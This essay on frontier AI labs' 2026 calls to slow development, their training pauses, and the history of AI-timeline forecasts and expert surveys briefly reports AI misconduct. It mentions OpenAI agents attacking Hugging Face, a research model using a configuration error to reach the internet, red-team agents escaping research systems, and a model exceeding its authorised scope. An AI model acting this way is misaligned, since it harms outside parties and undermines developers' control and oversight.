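On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if necessary. The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but said that the need for pacing would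 arise "at some point in the future".

By September some leaders thought that point had come. On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable.

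Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he believes an extra year or two would now be very useful. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
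2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect the public from its misuse but wouldn't slow Good's loop, since a company can use an unreleased model to do its research.

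None of this is much evidence against a race. In the two-company example, A and B are both going faster than they would like, so both would gladly sign a letter asking somebody to slow them both down, and both would keep going fast until somebody did.

The leaders also disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI prefers a cap on how far superintelligence exceeds human capability, with the cap rising as safety methods improve. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

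### The pauses of 2026

The companies' actions without an agreement are a better test of whether they are racing. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face incident, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

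OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported. It also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, thezvi notes.

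On 30 November, Anthropic announced its main delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

| Developer | What it held back | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
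|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Ended |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Missed its planned October date | OpenAI has released a later version, Astra 6.2 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Continuing until January or later |
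| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it has better safeguards against misuse | Continuing |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Newly adopted, as an experiment |

OpenAI paused training twice without a promise from its rivals to do the same, which counts against the simplest picture of a race, in which nobody ever stops first. But both pauses followed incidents in its own systems, and it resumed training within weeks. Company A would behave the same way if an accident raised its estimate of the harm to itself. The two pauses lasted about 25 days together, so even if OpenAI lost all that time, they would delay its March 2028 goal by less than a month.

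Anthropic's delay is a stronger case because, by its own account, the company acted before anything had gone wrong. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company also used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

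Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, which is a reason to believe the delay is real. But rivals who can't see a pause have little reason to slow down in return. Anthropic also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it gave up little that it could have sold that autumn.

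The 14-day rule is the only one of these measures aimed directly at self-improvement. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about 12% of the time before the next one arrived. The 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's proposed range would keep it out for 75%. Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides for itself which work qualifies.

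ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei called for a slowdown in the middle of that period. The finding doesn't show that he was insincere, because a company can hold back and still move faster than before, but as of October any restraint had not offset the acceleration.

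### Racing for customers

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that there is a race but thinks it is for "market share and investor cash", and adds that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa likewise told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

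These critics may well be right about the motive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, and Musk's xAI had earlier raised $20 billion to speed up its development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But a race for customers can lead to self-improving AI without anyone aiming at a singularity. If customers buy the most capable model, and having AI do the research is the quickest way to build it, a company that cares only about sales will automate its research too.

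Commercial rivalry can also slow research, because companies have a limited number of chips and can't use the ones serving customers for experiments. If laboratories gave customers most of their computing power, as Zuckerberg asked, research would slow, though revenue might rise. In September, however, he had implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Withholding a model from the public doesn't limit its use inside Meta, so his argument would be convincing only if the main danger came from releasing models too soon.

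### Governments and China

Many proposals for slowing AI development depend on governments. In June, before the employees' letter, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. If both governments mean what they say, the companies are also in a race between countries, which they can't end by agreeing among themselves.

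The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, does little to limit the pace of AI development. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors could help verify a slowdown if the companies agreed on one, but the accord doesn't commit them to slowing down. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help each government learn about the other's accidents but doesn't require either to slow down.

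The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. In November he gave three reasons for rejecting a complete pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is a reason to race, since the other two would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects that he wouldn't.

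## Earlier predicted dates and how they turned out

How much the rivalry between developers matters depends partly on how far away self-improving AI is. Since 1950, people have been predicting when machines would become as capable as humans, and nearly all the predicted dates that have passed were too early. Some forecasters relied on their own judgement, some extended curves of population or economic growth, and others calculated when computers would match the brain. They went wrong for different reasons.

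### Dates from judgement

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. He expected machines to succeed about 30% of the time by 2000, according to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, claimed that machines already thought, learned and created, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about forty years after the lecture, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions.

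Simon's most famous forecast was that "within twenty years" machines would be capable of any work a man can do. *Boys Who Cried AI* takes it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, though *This week in The History of AI* credits a different book, *The New Science of Management Decision*. If the forecast dates from 1965, its deadline was 1985. "Any work" includes physical work, so Simon's milestone was close to high-level machine intelligence, except that he didn't require the machines to be cheaper than people.

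Good was more careful. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted by organism.earth. If he meant a little over 50%, the failure is about as surprising as losing a coin toss. But his reasons for the date were thin. Armstrong and Sotala cite an earlier forecast of Good's, along with one of Armstrong's own, as examples of predictions based only on the predictor's feelings.

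Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. He is also quoted as predicting in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. That quotation comes from a magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach, and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so it probably shouldn't count for much against Minsky.

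In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030. Boys Who Cried AI counts him as wrong because 2023 passed without a superhuman intelligence. That is too harsh, because people could have the means to create one before they actually do, and his range for the event runs through 2030. In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That range has ended.

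### Developers' dates that have come due

Today's developers often predict nearer dates, so the dates in several of their forecasts have already passed. Each year, jessicata grades forecasts by developers and others, most recently in *2025 in ai predictions*. The table combines some of those grades with cases from Boys Who Cried AI.

| Forecaster | Made | Due | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
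| Zuckerberg | 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | A goal of better-than-human vision, hearing, language and general cognition | Missed as a whole, according to Boys Who Cried AI |
| Musk | 2020 | 2025 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | Wrong, according to Boys Who Cried AI |
| Musk | 2024 | 2025 | AI probably smarter than any single human | "Mostly false", according to jessicata |
| Amodei | 2025 | September 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | False "in the relevant sense", according to jessicata |
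| Musk | 2025 | End of 2026 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | Musk says it has arrived |

Musk announced on 22 November 2026, less than six weeks before his own deadline, that superintelligence had arrived. His 2025 definition is very demanding, because the claim is false if any person is still smarter at even one task. His forecasts for AI that exceeds all of humanity combined have also slipped. In 2024 he predicted 2029, and in 2026 he predicted 2031, five years away each time.

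Amodei didn't specify how to measure code in his forecast, and the grade can depend heavily on the measure. Readers of jessicata's review pointed out that counting lines is a natural choice. But a short script can generate millions of useless lines, so jessicata preferred to count code that large technology companies merge into their products, and believed that AI wrote less than 90% of that in September 2025.

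Boys Who Cried AI reports that in May 2026 Altman told a conference in Sydney he had been wrong to expect that AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He still thought that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology itself.

Most of the forecasts about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated progress. This doesn't show that most researchers expected too much, because people who publish striking short-range forecasts tend to expect a lot of AI. Other forecasts underestimated progress. In 2023, jessicata expected AI to keep failing at a kind of word puzzle that people find easy, but later conceded having underestimated language models.

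Some forecasts may turn out to have missed by only a short time. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. None of the models solved one that year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and if Alpöge and Claude's proof of it, announced in November 2026, holds up, McLau's forecast was wrong about the company but less than a year too early.

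### Growth that reaches infinity

Some forecasters have tried to avoid personal judgement by fitting an equation to historical data. Whether the equation predicts a singularity depends on the kind of growth it describes.

In exponential growth, a quantity N grows at a rate proportional to its size, so that dN/dt = aN, where a is a constant. N always takes the same time to double. A population that doubles every hundred years will be enormous after ten thousand years but still finite, and no date is special.

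In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The simplest case is dN/dt = aN², whose solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), where t is the current date and T is a fixed future date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a hundred years, the next takes fifty, then twenty-five. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two hundred years, and N becomes infinite at T, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

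Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this idea to the human population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. The paper argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so growth might speed up as numbers rise. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

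N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple case above. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, and they gave the date as Friday 13 November, plus or minus 5.5 years.

The formula in the 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted past estimates of world population with a typical error of about 7%. The paper calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It was also at least partly a joke. It ran the formula backwards and found that the first human, "Adam", must have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

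Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula's curve in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The population then fell quickly behind. At the start of 2020 the formula gave about 27 billion people, while the real population was about 7.8 billion. A year before doomsday, the formula required 179 billion. On the day itself the population was about 8.2 billion, Ta Nea reported in *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026).

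The forecast failed because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). A post quoted by Ta Nea calls the paper a forecast that helped prove itself wrong, but offers no evidence that the paper influenced anyone's decision about having children. Strictly, the paper predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, a condition that was stated in its subtitle and was not met.

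Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains why the date predicted in the 1960 paper was wrong. For most of history, more people produced more technology, and better technology fed more people. In the 1960s, population growth slowed and this loop weakened, because greater wealth no longer led to more potential inventors. AI could restore the loop by letting money buy more researchers directly. The mechanism in the 1960 paper might then return, but the population data can't show whether AI researchers would be good enough or cheap enough for that.

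David Roodman revived the approach in 2020 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, and used estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. In his model, people invest part of what they produce in technology and other means of producing more, and the returns can be large enough to make growth hyperbolic. Unlike von Foerster and colleagues, he added random shocks to the equation, so his model gives a range of dates instead of a single day. The median year for infinite output was 2047.

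Roodman didn't believe that output could become infinite. He treated the result as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, and as a reason to take drastic change seriously. His data are also weak, since most of the early figures are educated guesses. The world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the decades just before, but a hyperbola requires growth to keep speeding up. World population similarly followed von Foerster's curve for a long time, then departed from it when the curve became steep.

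### Computers and the brain

Most of the technical forecasts made between the late 1980s and 2022 relied on the price of computing power, which had fallen steadily for decades. Kurzweil's are the best known. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. His argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) goes roughly as follows:

1. The brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020.
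2. Researchers would need most of another decade to work out the software, largely by studying the brain, which leads to 2029.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would perform 10³⁵.
4. Ten billion human brains perform 10²⁶. The new machines would therefore have a billion times the computing power of humanity, and Kurzweil chose that as the point of the singularity.

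The billion is arbitrary, but the date depends much less on it than on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in 25 years requires computing power per dollar to double about every nine months. At that pace, a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward by only seven or eight years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same increase would take 66 years and the date would be about 2086.

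Boys Who Cried AI quotes Kurzweil as predicting in 1999 that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. The attribution is doubtful, because Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions".

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar calculation in 1988 and expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The computing power may well have arrived by then, but no computer had humanlike abilities. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, reports that, by one method associated with Moravec, brain-equivalent computing cost about $3 an hour by that time. He adds that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself outdoors like a bee.

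Comparing computing power with the brain's gives uncertain dates, because better software can make up for slower computers and estimates of how much calculation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser lists forecasts from this method that range from about 2019 to 2087. He found that people who allowed extra time for software seemed to take the figure "from one's gut", so their forecasts still relied on judgement. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used the same kind of comparison to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. That period ends in about 2033, so the forecast could still come true.

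Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Earlier forecasters had mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but Cotra focused on training because that process finds most of the software in modern AI.

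Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One of the lowest was the calculation a human brain does in its first thirty years or so, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds). The highest was all the calculation animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between depended on how large a neural network would have to be and how much training data it would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight. She then forecast how fast algorithms would improve and computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend, and calculated the chance that someone could afford the training in any given year. Her median was about 2050.

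In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, which shortened the expected wait from about thirty years in 2020 to about eighteen. She had adopted a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, thought that some kinds of training that needed less compute were more likely to be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected in some areas.

Cotra's method lets others change one assumption and see how the predicted date changes. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* did this with estimates from a forecasting tournament, but kept her distribution for the amount of training required. That distribution is the assumption with the least evidence, because the anchors differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁷ and nobody has trained a transformative AI to compare them with.

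### The collection of 95 predictions

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in the predicted dates. They used 257 statements about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The statements took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When people predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one, he used their date unadjusted.

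The predicted dates varied widely, and experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. But there was a cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead, the range given by 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as experts' (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI and were probably repeating old mistakes.

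They rejected one popular explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with others turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

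| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although some contain only a handful of people. Much of the cluster comes from AGI researchers and futurists, who probably chose their work partly because they expected results within their careers. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to predict a wait of more than 75 years as one of 10 to 25 years.

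AI Impacts, for which Grace was writing, had already cleaned its own copy of the data by removing duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI. This left 65 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a date in public tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because someone who expects AI in eighty years has less reason to announce it.

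AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a subtler flaw in the argument from the fifteen failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, with no AI, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines, on average, than the full set. If the timelines look the same, the older and newer predictions must differ in some way, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

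AI researchers have not always said that human-level AI was twenty years away. Six public predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the thirty-year median, but a survey of 63 researchers that Donald Michie published in 1973 had a median of fifty years, according to AI Impacts. That figure is rough because the survey offered no option between twenty and fifty years. Muehlhauser also thinks that people exaggerate the hype of the early decades, and that after about 1973 few experts saw human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

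He accepts a weaker form of the suspicion. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later seems overconfident. By his rough reading of a chart of predictions, the median date had moved about one year later every year, as it would if people weren't learning much from events.

### What a missed date is evidence of

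Until human-level AI exists, every predicted date that passes will have been too early. Some predictions may be too late, but nobody can identify them yet. A list of failed predictions compiled before the event therefore contains only dates that were too early, even if forecasters as a group tend to predict too late. A reader in 1968 who added the chess forecast to such a list and concluded that computers would never beat the world champion would also have been wrong.

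Skeptics' records have the same problem. In October 2015 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence, by which he meant AI able to do most human jobs, would not arrive within ten years, and he was right. But someone who repeats that prediction every year will be right until the last ten years before such AI arrives, and then wrong ten times in a row. Nobody can know that those ten predictions are wrong until the AI arrives, which is too late to be useful.

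A bad record makes a person's new forecasts less informative. Suppose an outsider gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and a forecaster then predicts that it will. If the forecaster is three times as likely to predict this when it is true as when it isn't, the outsider's estimate should rise to 25%. If the forecaster predicts it almost every year regardless, the estimate should stay at about 10%. Judging by their records, Musk is close to the second case and Simon is somewhere between the two, since Simon was badly wrong about work but roughly right that a computer would one day be chess champion.

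The early forecasters knew nothing about the systems of 2026. Simon was thinking of programs that followed hand-written rules, so his error in 1965 is some evidence that AI researchers tend to be optimistic, but almost none about whether Claude or Gemini can do research. That has to be judged from the systems themselves. Armstrong and Sotala suggested checking forecasters on the partial predictions they make along the way, which is possible for some later forecasting panels and for AI 2027. Carie Mullins's 2012 review of technology forecasts, cited by Muehlhauser, suggests that people who extrapolate measured trends are usually more accurate than experts who rely on judgement. Von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated such a trend, and it held for about another thirty years.

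## Surveys of experts, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

People who volunteer a date for human-level AI often expect it soon. A survey also reaches researchers who would never publish a forecast, and repeating it can show whether opinion in the field is changing. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms add people who are good at forecasting but may know little about AI. The latest medians from these sources run from August 2028 to 2098, and much of that range comes from how the questions are worded.

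### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, starting in 2016. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

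AI Impacts' main question is when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". They must also assume that science continues without major disruption, even if they expect a war or a worldwide ban on AI research. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi calls doing every task "a very high bar".

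Each respondent gives several points on a curve of probability against time. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each set of points, averages the curves, and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%, rather than the middle respondent's answer. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047. People usually quote the survey for a date in the 2040s, but the same averaged curve also gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at everything by 2027.

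AI Impacts words the question differently for other respondents, asking when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the 50% dates for both versions. The number of respondents comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
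| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier by 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the last two surveys. But each survey reaches a different set of people, so some of the change could be due to who replied. A separate survey in late 2019 included some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. Their 50% date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the change was not statistically significant because the group was small.

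### Every task or every occupation

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that each respondent gets only one version of the question, so the gap doesn't mean that any researcher gave contradictory answers. But with this many respondents, the two groups should have given similar dates if the wording made no difference.

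Nobody has a good explanation for the size of the gap. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey also find it unclear, and think definitions and phrasing may account for part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes respondents think of their own daily work, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and priests.

The gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the date for tasks moved between 2016 and 2024. The 2042 date therefore reflects only the views of the AI researchers who happened to get one of the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two versions of the 2023 survey and recommends a range instead of a median, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is less misleading than a single median, though it averages two answers that can't both be right.

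The direction of change seems less sensitive to wording than the dates are. Since 2022 the date for tasks has moved earlier by about 18 years and the date for occupations by 66. Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers' opinions about whether AI could end very badly seem steadier than their opinions about when it will be able to do everything.

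### Would the loop run away?

Neither date is much use for predicting a singularity, because Good's loop requires only machines that do AI research. AI Impacts asks about the loop separately. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, lists three questions about an intelligence explosion, and AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical since.

The most direct question asks respondents how likely an argument about AI progress is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In 2023, about three in ten respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, about a quarter gave it roughly even odds, and a little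 under half thought it unlikely. The 2016 answers were similar.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence by 14 years but barely changed their views on whether self-improvement would be explosive. This may be because they had seen how capable new models were, but had not yet seen what happens when AI does nearly all AI research. The question about explosive self-improvement also assumes that AI does nearly all the research, without specifying when. Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher gives a 40% chance that this condition is met by 2036, and a 45% chance that an explosion would follow if it were. These answers imply only an 18% chance of an explosion starting by 2036.

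Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the same split. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting programmers to developing AI autonomously, but disagreed about what would follow. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

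The news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers when they expected recursive self-improvement, in an online poll held between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined the term as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% said it already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Even with a random sample of 103 people, the 26% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and an online poll is unlikely to be random.

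Only 6% of the same researchers thought superintelligence exists, so most of those who believe AI is already improving itself must think its gains from doing so have been limited so far. That is closer to what Brin and Pichai describe at Google than to Good's intelligence explosion.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute also consults superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in tournaments on shorter-range questions. In 2022 it held a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. They worked in teams and had to explain their reasoning to one another.

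One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050, while the median expert gave it 45.5%. Only 12 to 15 experts answered, and five of them specialised in AI. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the institute asked a larger group about AGI by 2070, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The medians were lower, at 13% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, even though the deadline was twenty years later. The stricter definition probably explains part of this, but the questionnaire also had no prizes for accuracy and no discussion.

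The institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which sends monthly questions to computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available AI system has to meet two conditions:

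- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
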